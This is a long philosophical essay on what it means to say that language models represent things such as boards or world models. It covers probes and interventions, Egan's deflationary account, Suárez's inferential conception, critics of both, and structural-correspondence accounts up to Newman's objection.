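# Deflationary accounts of representation and the evidence for world models in language models

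## What it means to say that a language model represents something

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that engineers tune using examples instead of setting by hand. Researchers who study these networks often describe them as representing things beyond the text, such as a game board, a map or the laws of motion. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes such a description true of a brain, and they now disagree about language models too. Some require an internal structure that matches the thing represented. Others hold a deflationary account, on which calling something a representation doesn't presuppose any special relation between it and what it represents. Many deflationary accounts justify talk of representation by its usefulness.

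Take one claim from this research. Researchers trained a small network on nothing but lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on a grid. They then said that the network represents the board. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the experiment a classic, and people cite it constantly in arguments about what larger models contain. The claim could mean at least three things:

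- A researcher can work out the position on the board from the numbers inside the network.
- The network contains states whose relations to one another match the relations among the squares, and its choice of moves depends on that match.
- Describing the network as keeping track of a board helps people explain its moves, predict them or change them.

Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the others. A researcher could recover information from the network that the network itself doesn't use. Talking about a board could also greatly help researchers understand the network even if nothing inside it is laid out like one.

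### From tokens to activations

Software first cuts a language model's input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer updates the vector at each position by mixing in information from other positions, with more weight on the relevant ones. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", this can carry information about "class" to the position of "it". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a stream running through the network at each position, with every layer reading from the stream and writing its result back. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a probability for every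 token in the vocabulary.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. They change with each input, whereas the weights are numbers set during training that then stay the same. If a layer has a thousand activations at some position in the text, they specify a point in a thousand-dimensional space, which is why researchers speak of directions and distances inside a network.

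Training adjusts the weights to improve one quantity, the probability of the next token given the tokens before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", the network should assign a high probability to "be". When it assigns too low a probability to the token that actually comes next, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability, and it repeats this over millions or billions of examples. Companies that build chatbots then train the network further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers.

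A network trained only to predict the next token could still represent other things, such as boards or cities. Millière and Buckner call the opposite inference, that the network only predicts tokens and so cannot represent anything else, the redescription fallacy, because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. The objective does not settle how the network arrives at its predictions. The network might track the board or use some simpler method, and researchers have to examine the trained network to find out which.

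### Vehicle and content, probe and intervention

The vocabulary of interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, is muddled. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher reviews how the field uses the word "feature". In a paper on image networks, Chris Olah and colleagues use it both for parts of the network, such as curve detectors in the early layers, and for things in the picture, such as a cat's eyes and whiskers.

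Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical or computational state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the vehicle is about. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. In the Othello network, the vehicle would be some pattern of activations, and the content might be that a certain square holds a black disc. Content can be accurate or inaccurate, so if the square is empty, the network misrepresents the board. The pattern of activations, considered apart from its content, is neither right nor wrong. "Which layer holds this?" is a question about vehicles, whereas "Does the network represent dogs, or only fluffy-looking things?" is about content. An experiment can answer one question without answering the other.

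Researchers usually look for a candidate vehicle with a probe, a simple model trained to read a chosen property from the activations. Millière and Buckner's example is grammatical number. A researcher runs many sentences through a language model, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to sort them by whether the sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the probe also correctly sorts activations from sentences outside its training data, the activations carry information about number.

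That is a modest finding. In their 2024 paper, the same two philosophers imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, an observer might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. A probe can also detect something that is only correlated with the property of interest.

Researchers use interventions to test whether the network uses the information. They change the activations and check whether the output changes as they would expect if the activations had the claimed content. The crudest intervention is ablation, which switches off part of the network. Its results are hard to interpret because networks tend to spread one piece of information over many units and use one unit for several purposes, so switching off a unit disturbs more than the researcher intended.

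Activation patching is more precise. The researcher gives the model "The capital of France is" and saves the activations. Then the researcher gives it "The capital of Germany is" and replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the first run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried information that the answer depended on. A failed probe or patch can mean only that the researcher looked in the wrong place, so positive results are generally stronger evidence than negative ones.

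As Millière and Buckner point out, a probe and an intervention can show that a pattern carries information and affects behaviour. Even clean results from both don't show what the pattern is supposed to be about, and without knowing that, we can't say when it would misrepresent something. A theory of content has to specify this or give a reason for doing without it.

### What people mean by a world model

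The phrase "world model" raises the same problems on a larger scale. At a minimum it means an internal stand-in for the state or workings of whatever produced the data, but authors differ on how much more they require. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, collects several definitions from the AI literature and finds no agreed one. She also passes on a helpful scale from Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT, who orders models by the questions they can answer and takes the solar system as his example:

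- A look-up table holds stored answers to a fixed set of questions and has nothing to offer on any other.
- A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow.
- An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, gives tomorrow's positions. It cannot show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier.
- A simulator with gravity built in can answer that question too.

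Some people who say that a language model has a world model mean that it has a record of the current state, such as which discs are on the board or which character in a story has the key. This roughly corresponds to the map, or to the orrery if the record is updated as events happen. Others mean a simulator. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, a world model is defined as something that predicts what comes next from the current state and a possible action. A system could have an excellent record of the board and still be unable to try out moves before making them. Mitchell knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulators in language models when she wrote.

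A looser usage rests on behaviour alone. If a system answers questions about a city as well as someone with a map would, one may say that it has a map, regardless of how it works inside. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, take a similar position about beliefs. They hold that our ordinary practice of saying that a language model answers a question already justifies ascribing to it the beliefs that answering presupposes, without examining the network first. Applied to world models, this reasoning would make many probing experiments irrelevant, and anyone who finds those experiments informative presumably wants more than behavioural evidence.

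Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is a well-known proponent of one side of the public argument. In March 2023 he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, that a network which learns to predict the next word accurately is learning a world model, because text is "a projection of the world". According to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), they recorded the conversation the day after the launch of GPT-4. His example, in the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), is a detective novel that breaks off just before the culprit's name. He suggests that a reader has to have understood the plot to predict that word well. The example illustrates how demanding prediction can be, but it does not show that a network predicts the word by building a model of the events, since shallower cues in the text might also narrow down the suspects.

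Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, is the best-known sceptic. Mitchell counts him among those who think language models succeed largely through approximate retrieval from memorised text. While still at Meta, he wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence".

In November 2025 Sutskever again compared training text to "the whole world as projected by people onto text", in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Ilya Sutskever*. But he added that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A few days later he clarified that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder reported in *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). In August 2026, when his new company's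 first model was apparently close to release, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* described him as silent.

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and founded a company, AMI, to build what he calls world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he argued on stage in Paris in July 2026 that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. In a lecture at Sciences Po on 16 September 2026, he called them "very limited" (in French). Alliancy's report of the lecture, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), contrasts next-word prediction with LeCun's design, JEPA, which is meant to build an internal representation of its surroundings.

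Sutskever and LeCun contradict each other less directly than people usually suggest. Sutskever claimed in 2023 that a network contains "some representation of the process that produced the text". LeCun's recent statements are mostly about where the technology will lead, and he wants world models that understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. A language model could contain many maps and records without having that kind of understanding.

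### Success for the system and success for the investigator

People on all sides of these arguments appeal to success in practice. This can mean the system's success, which is how well the network does its task, including under changed conditions, or the investigator's success, which is how well describing the network in terms of content helps people explain, predict or change what it does.

In the grammar example, the system succeeds when it continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is". The investigator succeeds when the description "this pattern represents the number of the subject" leads to correct predictions, such as that erasing the pattern will disrupt verb agreement. Suppose the system uses a plural verb with a singular subject. Millière and Buckner describe how a researcher could check whether the probe reads "plural" from the activations, push them towards "singular",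 and see whether the verb becomes singular. If it does, the investigator has used the description to explain the system's mistake, and so has succeeded in a case where the system failed.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a description of what a network detects will predict its behavior. Mitchell recounts how researchers trained a network to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. It did well on pictures like those it had trained on, but the researchers noticed that it was more likely to label a picture malignant if there was a ruler in it, because malignant lesions in their data had more often been photographed beside one. "It detects malignancy" would have been a poor guide to how the network labeled pictures unlike its training data.

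The distinction matters because the two philosophical camps appeal to different kinds of success. On a structural account, an internal match with the world helps explain why the system does well. On some deflationary accounts, talk of content is justified by its usefulness to the investigator. An argument from a network's high score to the usefulness of calling its states representations, or the reverse, is missing a step.

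How a network can be expected to behave also depends on which claim the evidence supports. If researchers have shown only that a probe can read the board state from the network's activations, this gives no grounds for predicting how the network will play unfamiliar games, because it may choose its moves without using that information. If they have shown that the network relies on a match between its internal states and the board, there is some reason to expect legal moves in positions that never occurred in training, as long as the match holds there. If the case for saying that the network represents a board is that this description has proved useful, it supports predictions only for roughly the uses people have already tried.

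The same differences matter for safety. An engineer might use a probe on a model's activations to flag statements that the model's internal states mark as false. If the model doesn't use the information the probe reads, its output can change while the reading stays the same. The probe may also have learned the wrong property. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had proposed for detecting truth, and Millière and Buckner report that these did worse than chance on negations of the statements used to train them. A probe that responds to something like "sounds like a plain sentence from Wikipedia" would produce this pattern, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value but barely changes how it sounds.

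## Deflationary accounts of representation

If a probe tracks truth in plain sentences but fails on their negations, it is tempting to ask what the activations it reads were really about. Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, thinks that the causal facts narrow down the answers to such a question without picking out one. The rest depends on what the person asking wants to explain. She developed this account for brains, though little in it turns on the system being biological. Egan's *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, opens with the basic deflationary claim, that representation presupposes no special relation, and adds two more:

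- Content is not essential to a state. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
- People always attribute content for some purpose, as a way of describing features of a system that are not themselves about anything.

Egan's case starts from philosophers' long and unsuccessful attempt to say in purely causal or biological terms what gives a state its content. *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* argues that each proposal leaves too many candidates for that content. If a state means "cat" because cats cause it, it could also mean "cat-shaped pattern on the retina", because those patterns cause it too. If a state instead means whatever its structure matches, it could mean many things, because the same structure matches many things. This also makes it unclear when a state is in error. When a stuffed toy sets off the state, the state is wrong if it means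 "cat" but right if it means "cat-shaped pattern".

### The adding machine

Egan's simplest example is a machine that adds. She describes it at three levels:

| Level | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Vehicles | s₁, s₂ | s₃ |
| Physical states | p₁, p₂ | p₃ |

Two mappings connect the levels. The realization function, f_R, sorts the machine's physical states into types and ignores differences that don't matter to how it works, so that two slightly different voltages might count as the same state. These types are the vehicles. The interpretation function, f_I, then assigns a number to each vehicle. The machine adds if, whenever s₁ and s₂ together cause s₃,

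f_I(s₃) = f_I(s₁) + f_I(s₂)

All the causes and effects are in the lower two rows, and nothing in the machine responds to the fact that s₁ stands for 2. But the top row lets an engineer describe compactly how the states follow one another, and so predict what the machine will do with every pair of inputs.

Egan calls the numbers in the top row mathematical contents. She uses the term cognitive content for what people usually mean when they talk about representation, such as a state being about a face or a fly. Her deflationary claims apply most strongly to cognitive content.

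### The theory and the gloss

Egan holds that the theory proper, the part of a scientific account that does the explaining, specifies three things: the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the algorithm and structures that compute it, and the environmental facts that make computing it useful. Her standard example is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which a mechanism takes in the light intensity at each point of an image and computes how quickly intensity changes across the image. This helps an animal see because, in ordinary surroundings, sharp changes in intensity tend to occur at the edges of objects.

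Egan holds that these components are enough to explain why the animal usually sees what is there and why it sometimes doesn't. A scientist who adds that the mechanism's output represents an edge is giving a gloss, an informal description in terms of content. The gloss connects the mathematics to the ability people wanted explained, which they think of as seeing. It also lets them classify the mechanism's outputs as accurate or mistaken. Early in an investigation, it can stand in for a mechanism that nobody has found yet.

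Philosophers have argued for decades about what a frog's brain represents when the frog shoots out its tongue at a passing insect. The brain state that triggers the strike could represent a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing, since in a pond the same object is generally all three. Egan thinks that the choice among these contents depends on what a scientist is trying to explain. A scientist explaining the frog's place in its ecosystem will say "fly", one explaining how the state helps the frog survive will say "food", and one studying how the frog's visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". A frog that responds in the same way to a pellet flicked past it by an experimenter misrepresents the pellet if the scientist has chosen "fly", but not if the scientist has chosen "small dark moving thing".

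Orlandi (2026) argues in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* that our inability to say exactly what the frog's or toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that the answer depends on our interests. For Orlandi, some interpretations are better than others because of how and where the mechanism works. Orlandi also thinks that Egan begs the question when she says that the same state could have had another content. If part of the auditory system computed the same function as Marr's edge detector, it would still be an open question whether the two were in the same kind of state.

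Egan can accept much of this, because she too requires a reading to fit the mechanism and its surroundings. She and Orlandi disagree about the readings that meet this requirement. In an ordinary pond, "fly" and "small dark moving thing" both meet it, and it is hard to see what further fact about the frog would decide between them. An experiment with pellets shows what triggers the state, but not whether the frog has made a mistake.

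### What Egan is a realist about

In judging what a state represents, Egan considers usefulness only when several readings fit the facts. If someone proposed that part of a system represents share prices on the Dow Jones index, she would first want to see that its states follow the market, which requires a causal connection between the two, barring an extraordinary coincidence.

She is also a realist about vehicles. She compares them to genes, which biologists identify by their role in making proteins, ignoring some of their chemistry. Genes are still real, and so are the states that f_R picks out, which have their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them. This separates her from fictionalists, who treat representations as a convenient fiction.

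In her view, a theory posits representations only if it identifies vehicles, gives them a causal role in some capacity, and assigns them contents. Psychological theories that describe perception as ideal statistical reasoning, without specifying the states and processes that carry it out, do not yet posit representations, she says. She explicitly allows that patterns of activation in a neural network can qualify. A researcher would meet her conditions by finding a pattern that affects a network's output and usefully describing it as being about a board, but not by only watching the network play well.

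### Models that people use

Philosophers of science have had a parallel debate about scientists' models, graphs and equations. One view is that a model represents its target because the two are similar, or because they are isomorphic, meaning that their parts correspond one to one and stand in the same relations. Mauricio Suárez (2003) gave five arguments against this view in *Scientific Representation*.

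- Scientists represent things by many means. Some models share a structure with their target, others resemble it in looser ways, and sometimes users simply stipulate what stands for what. No single relation is at work in all of them.
- Representation has the wrong logic to be similarity or isomorphism. An engineer's drawing represents the Forth Rail Bridge in Scotland, but the bridge doesn't represent the drawing, and the drawing doesn't represent itself. Similarity and isomorphism both run in two directions, and everything is similar and isomorphic to itself.
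- Models can misrepresent. They can be inaccurate, and people can also mistake what a model is a model of. A theory on which a model represents whatever it matches has trouble with both.
- A match is not necessary. Scientists treat many theories as representing systems to which they are not isomorphic. Similarity can also point the wrong way: the bull and the knife in Picasso's *Guernica* look like a bull and a knife, but the painting represents the atrocities of Franco's side in the Spanish Civil War.
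- A match is not sufficient. A laptop is extremely similar to every other laptop of the same model and represents none of them. If someone scribbled an equation at random and it happened to describe how a species of fish breeds as rivers warm, few people would say that the equation had represented the fish all along.

The laptop and the fish are examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation*, which also reports the main reply. Otávio Bueno and Steven French argue that without at least a partial match between model and target, the success of models would be a miracle. They also doubt that paintings have much to teach us about science. Their point about success is good, but Suárez was asking a different question, which was what makes something a representation at all, including a bad one. A very inaccurate map of a city is still a map of that city. Chakravartty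 (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, calls the conflict between the two camps only apparent. One side emphasises objective relations between a model and its target, and the other emphasises what people do with the model, so both may be partly right.

Suárez, in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, proposes two conditions in place of a theory. A represents B only if:

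1. the representational force of A points towards B, and
2. A allows competent and informed people to draw specific inferences about B.

A thing's representational force is its capacity to lead an informed user to think of its target. This force comes from how people intend to use the thing, so a spiral staircase can stand for a spring in one lesson and for DNA in another. The inference condition rules out arbitrary signs. The drawing of the Forth Bridge, for example, could serve as an emblem of Edinburgh, but nobody could learn anything specific about Edinburgh by studying it.

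Suárez also imagines declaring that two pens are ships and the sheet of paper under them is the sea. By moving the pens, one can infer that the ships' paths might cross and that the ships might collide. If the paper stands for the ships and the pens for the sea, one can no longer draw that inference. The conclusions need not be true. A photograph of Suárez waving a Union Jack could lead a sensible person to conclude, wrongly, that he is British.

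He presents the conditions as necessary but does not claim that they are sufficient. He also declines to look for a deeper relation beneath them, although the inference condition does require A to have some internal structure that supports the reasoning. In particular cases, what supports the reasoning may well be an isomorphism. He denies only that representation consists in isomorphism.

Suárez wrote his conditions for things that people use as models, so applying them to neural networks requires care. Suppose a researcher reads the position of a game from a network's activations and infers facts about the game from that reading. By Suárez's conditions, the reading represents the game for the researcher, even if the network makes no use of the activations. This would not satisfy Egan, who wants the vehicle to have a causal role in what the network does.

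### What the notion does for a science

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Andrew Richmond asks what talking about representations enables neuroscientists to do. Richmond thinks that philosophers have been answering the wrong question. They assume that neuroscientists' explanations in terms of representations work by attributing a special property to parts of the brain, and then try to define that property.

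He answers that it lets them use the structure of one domain as a model of another. Suppose someone finds a computer on a beach and wants to know how it works. She will probably use logic as a model of the wiring, treating the electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and testing hypotheses such as "this part computes AND". Similarly, researchers studying the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated the movements of the heavens, describe one of its parts, a pin that slides in a slot, in terms of an irregularity in the Moon's motion. From this description, they can work out what the part does and which features of the sky to compare it with.

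On Richmond's account, neuroscientists do the same with brains. They know how the outward path of a foraging mouse relates to the shortest way home, and they use this relation as a hypothesis about what goes on in the mouse's head. Richmond therefore says that scientists use the environment to model the brain, which reverses the common claim that the brain models the environment. The method fails if the resulting model of the brain's causal structure is inaccurate. On this view, scientists who call it a misrepresentation when someone sees a face in an electrical socket are only marking the case as a departure from the pattern that their model is meant to capture. They can set such cases aside, or study them if they reveal something about the mechanism.

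Richmond thinks his view gives Egan's a firmer basis. Critics say that deflationists face a dilemma: if being a representation is trivial, they have in effect abolished representations, and if it is substantial, they are ordinary realists. Richmond replies that the dilemma arises only for people who offer an account of what a representation is, and he offers none. This avoids the dilemma, but it also leaves him with nothing to say to someone who wants to know whether a system has representations and isn't trying to model it.

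A stronger pragmatism goes back to Richard Rorty and Robert Brandom. Rorty attacked the idea that minds or theories mirror the world. Brandom argued that a claim's meaning consists in what follows from it and what would entitle someone to make it, within a practice in which people ask one another for reasons. Both drew on Wilfrid Sellars, who distinguished explaining an event by its causes from placing it in the "space of reasons". Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, treats Egan as an heir of Sellars from the opposite, "right" wing, for whom cognitive science explains what it studies by its causes.

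Some of Suárez's later work moves in the same direction as Rorty and Brandom. *Deflationary Representation, Inference, and Practice* (Suárez 2015) distinguishes three ways of being a deflationist about scientific representation: having no theory of it, having a minimal one, or explaining it by use. In every case, Suárez denies that representation reduces to a property of models, of their targets or of the relation between them. He says that representation in an area of science, if it is anything at all, is "nothing but that practice". To find out what a language model's sentences mean, a pragmatist of this sort would look at how people use them and at whether anyone can hold the model to what follows from them. She would not expect an experiment on activations to establish their meaning.

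These views all connect representation with success, but they differ on whose success matters. For Egan, the theory proper explains the system's success without mentioning cognitive content, and ascribing content is justified by its usefulness to the investigator. For Suárez, people who reason with a model must be able to draw inferences from it, but the model itself doesn't have to succeed at anything. Richmond's measure of success is whether scientists end up with an accurate account of a system's causes. The followers of Rorty and Brandom appeal to the standards of a community, which can count a use of "represents" as correct or incorrect without anyone having looked inside the system. None of these philosophers infers that a system represents something merely because it does well.

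### Finding a vehicle without its content

Egan treats vehicles as real and contents as optional, which requires that scientists can identify the vehicles without relying on the contents. Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that neuroscientists can't do this, because a brain has many signals and nothing marks any of them as a vehicle. Experimenters look for activity that correlates with something they chose in advance, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally treat the activity as representing it. They then revise their ideas of the content and the vehicle together, perhaps deciding that the timing of a cell's firing matters rather than its rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells. Mace and Roskies think that if content guides the search at every step, leaving content out of the theory is arbitrary.

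In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that they have confused content with the things that help to determine it. Certain cells respond to the cue, which is an experimental variable, and this causal fact belongs to the theory proper. Whether the cells therefore mean "cue", or something else that fits equally well, is a further question that depends partly on the scientist's purposes. She agrees that a provisional reading can lead scientists to a vehicle, but says it doesn't follow that the reading is part of what they found. She adds that scientists want their theories to hold in environments where the original gloss would make no sense.

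Interpretability researchers are in a similar position. They can record every activation in a network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain, but a space of a thousand dimensions contains infinitely many directions, and a probe finds one by training on labels that a person chose. Egan's reply works well as long as the researchers can state their result without the label, by saying that the direction varies with a particular property of the input and that moving the activations along it changes the output in a particular way. It works less well if slightly different labels lead to different directions, each with some effect on the output. Which direction counted as the vehicle would then depend on the labels the researchers had chosen, and Egan would be close to the position Mace and Roskies expect her to reach, which is pragmatism about both vehicles and contents.

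### Trouble with the numbers

Marco Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, challenges what looks like the safest part of the account, its mathematical contents. He argues that if cognitive contents are too indeterminate to belong in a theory, mathematical ones are too. For example, a component with two possible signals, @ and #, might output @ only when both of its inputs are @. It computes AND if @ means "true", and OR if @ means "false". Building it into a larger machine doesn't settle which function it computes, because one can swap "true" and "false" throughout. Egan's adder has the same problem. If its states stand for American presidents in order of office, the machine that took 7 and 9 to 16 now takes Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln.

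Egan's *Precis* suggests an answer. She sees little point in asking whether a mechanism really represents particular numbers or vectors. In her view, describing a mechanism as computing a function involves treating its inputs and outputs as numbers, and the description is justified if it captures how the mechanism's states cause one another. Orlandi explains the idea with Egan's comparison to measurement. An object can have a mass of seven grams without standing in any interesting relation to the number seven. The swap between AND and OR is then as harmless as the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, because both descriptions capture the same pattern of causes. But Orlandi wonders whether "content" is still the right word for this. If it isn't, Egan's theory proper includes no content of any kind, and her position is more consistent and more radical than her vocabulary suggests.

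Facchin's other objection concerns artificial networks that classify images. Someone can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network will confidently give it the wrong label. Other networks often give the altered photograph the same wrong label, although they have different weights and sometimes different designs. Because the networks make the same mistake despite having different mathematical contents, Facchin concludes that the mathematics cannot explain the mistake. He notes that researchers' explanations mention what the networks pick up on in the images. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, for example, proposed that the networks rely on features that help to predict the labels but that small alterations can disrupt.

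A deflationist can reply that this explanation belongs to the third component of the theory proper. The correlation between certain faint patterns in photographs and certain labels is a fact about the networks' environment, and different networks could all have learned to exploit it. Facchin anticipates an appeal to the environment and objects that the errors carry over even between networks with different training data. This objection is not decisive, because two collections of photographs can contain the same faint patterns. He is right, however, that researchers with only a description of the computation were surprised by these errors. Explaining a network's mistakes requires knowing what its inputs are like as well as what it does with them.

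### Does content explain anything?

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's tests for including content in a theory and argues that some contents pass. His example is a study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao of cells in the brains of macaques that respond to faces. Chang and Tsao described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape (such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes) and 25 for its appearance apart from shape (such as the texture of the skin). They found that each cell responds roughly according to a dot product, in which one multiplies each of these numbers by a weight specific to the cell and adds up the results:

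response = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₀x₅₀

Some cells give most of their weight to shape and others to appearance. Heemskerk says that both kinds compute the same function, so the researchers must be telling them apart by what they represent.

One could answer that cells with different weights compute different functions. Heemskerk replies that the mathematics doesn't explain why the weights have the values they do, and that they are relevant to recognising anyone only because of their connection with features of real faces. Egan also includes that connection, among the facts about the environment. Heemskerk thinks those facts are too loose, because faces are also correlated with hands, which play no part in recognising faces. He would restrict content to what the system can detect and what later stages of processing can extract from the signal.

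This restriction is the most useful part of his paper for people who study neural networks, since a probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces accurately from the activity of about 200 cells, which shows that the information was available to them but leaves open whether the monkey's brain uses it. They proposed that the brain reads it in the same simple way, and Heemskerk grants that this needs further testing.

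It is less clear whether he has refuted Egan. Facts about what a system can detect and what its later stages can extract are causal, so she could add them to the theory proper without calling them content. He also concedes to Egan that saying these cells represent faces is only a gloss, because Chang and Tsao did not define "face" by measurements. They did define "shape" that way, so he counts it as a genuine content.

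Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that much of cognition involves no content. According to a review of their 2013 book *Radicalizing Enactivism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think that if an internal state reliably occurs whenever some condition holds, we can learn from this when the state will occur, but not what it means. Their chapter *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that deflationists have given up the main reason for positing representations. If talk of representation is just convenient labelling, it doesn't explain how anything thinks, and deflationists ought to conclude that some thinking has no content.

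Egan agrees that content causes nothing and that, strictly speaking, the explanation is complete without it, but she denies that this is a defect. When biochemists explained life by chemical reactions, they left out the vital spark people had believed in, and any successful explanation of representation will similarly seem to leave out its subject. The gloss connects the explanation to what people wanted to understand.

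Egan and her two critics may therefore agree on the causal facts. They disagree about whether to keep the word "representation", and experiments can partly test whether it is worth keeping. If Hutto and Myin are right that the label adds nothing, researchers who drop it should be able to predict and change a system's behaviour just as well. If those researchers are slower to find mechanisms or miss connections between them, the label is useful to researchers even though it is not one of the causes of the behaviour.

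### What to ask of an interpretability result

A deflationist who reads that a language model represents something will first want the result described in causal terms. Which activations did the researchers find, and what in the input do they vary with? How does the output change when someone alters them, and what do the later layers compute from them? What features of the text the network processes make this computation a good way to predict the next token? A paper can answer some of these questions well and leave others open, and saying that the model "represents" something doesn't answer the open ones.

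In ordinary English text, the pattern of activations that a probe reads as "plural subject" might vary with at least a plural subject, a recent noun ending in "s", and a coming plural verb. Experiments can separate some of these. "The children" is plural without ending in "s", while "the news" ends in "s" but takes a singular verb. If the pattern follows the grammar in both cases, interpreting it as a response to the letter "s" is wrong, whatever purpose the interpretation serves.

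"The subject is plural" and "the verb should be plural" are harder to separate, because in standard English they are nearly always true together. The first describes the pattern by its cause and the second by its effect, as "fly" and "food" do for the frog. A researcher who studies how the network processes a sentence will probably prefer the first label, and one who wants to change its output may prefer the second. Egan would let each researcher use the label that helps.

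A deflationist would still expect the label "plural subject" to be useful for something. It adds to the causal facts if it leads someone to try sentences that the original experiment left out, such as ones with two nouns joined by "and", and to predict correctly what the network will do with them. If it suggests nothing beyond the sentences already tested, a list of those sentences and their effects would be just as useful.

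## Structural correspondence accounts of representation

A driver can use a map, but not a list of place names, to work out which town lies between two others, because the marks on the map are related to each other in ways that match the relations among the towns. Philosophers who defend structural accounts think that some brain states work like maps, and that they represent the surroundings because the brain uses such a match. If they are right, what a state represents is a fact about the system, and a researcher can be wrong about it even when her description is useful.

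### The definition

A structural correspondence is a mapping from internal states to outside things under which relations among the states preserve relations among the things. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the vehicles, R a relation among them, and S a relation among the outside things. R corresponds to S if some function f assigns an outside thing to each vehicle so that, for every pair of vehicles,

R(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if S(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

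Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, takes this definition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. To see how it works, suppose that one layer of a tiny network has only two activations, and that it produces these vectors when the input mentions one of three invented towns:

| Vehicle | Activations | Town, f(v) |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | (1, 1) | Ashby |
| v₂ | (1, 4) | Barton |
| v₃ | (5, 4) | Corley |

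Ashby is 30 km from Barton, Barton is 40 km from Corley, and Corley is 50 km from Ashby. The corresponding distances between their vectors, v₁, v₂ and v₃, are 3, 4 and 5 units. Let R be "less than 4.5 units apart" and S be "less than 45 km apart". R holds between v₁ and v₂ and between v₂ and v₃, but not between v₁ and v₃. S holds between the corresponding pairs of towns and no others, so R corresponds to S.

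The match could have failed. If v₃ were at (4, 1), it would be 3 units from v₁, and R would hold between them even though Corley is 50 km from Ashby. The other two pairs would still match. Many defenders allow partial matches like this, and Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, develop a graded version of the definition.

The two relations can differ in kind, as distance between vectors and distance on the ground do here. The function can also assign the same town to two vehicles, for example if the network produces slightly different vectors for a town's English and Welsh names. Some philosophers used to rule this out by requiring a one-to-one match. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, now calls that a strange condition, since there is no reason a system shouldn't have two ways of representing one thing.

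### Why a match is too easy to find

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, and nothing about its other qualities. A year later, Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. His argument also threatens any theory on which a state represents whatever it matches:

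1. A collection of things has no structure by itself. It has a structure only with respect to some relation among its members.
2. On Russell's own definition, any set of pairs counts as a relation, however arbitrary it looks.
3. Choose any structure, and any collection with the right number of members. Assign each member to one position in the structure.
4. Define a relation that holds between two members exactly when the structure links their positions.
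5. With respect to that relation, the collection has the chosen structure.

Saying that things have a certain structure with respect to some relation or other therefore specifies only how many of them there are. In the towns example, the three vectors form three pairs, so a symmetric relation such as nearness can hold among them in 2³ = 8 patterns. One of the eight will match the towns' pattern, whatever it is, even if the vectors are scattered at random. A hundred vectors form 4,950 pairs, which allows 2⁴⁹⁵⁰ patterns.

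Even a set of pairs chosen to fit a structure can match a real relation. Newman considers four objects called a, α, β and γ, and a structure that links only a to each of the other three. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" holds between exactly those pairs, and it is a real relation, though a trivial one. Anyone who objects that a set of pairs chosen to fit isn't a real relation therefore has to separate important relations from trivial ones, and Newman saw no way to do this when we know nothing about the relations except which things they link. He concluded that a claim about structure is informative only if it concerns a definite relation that we can identify in some other way.

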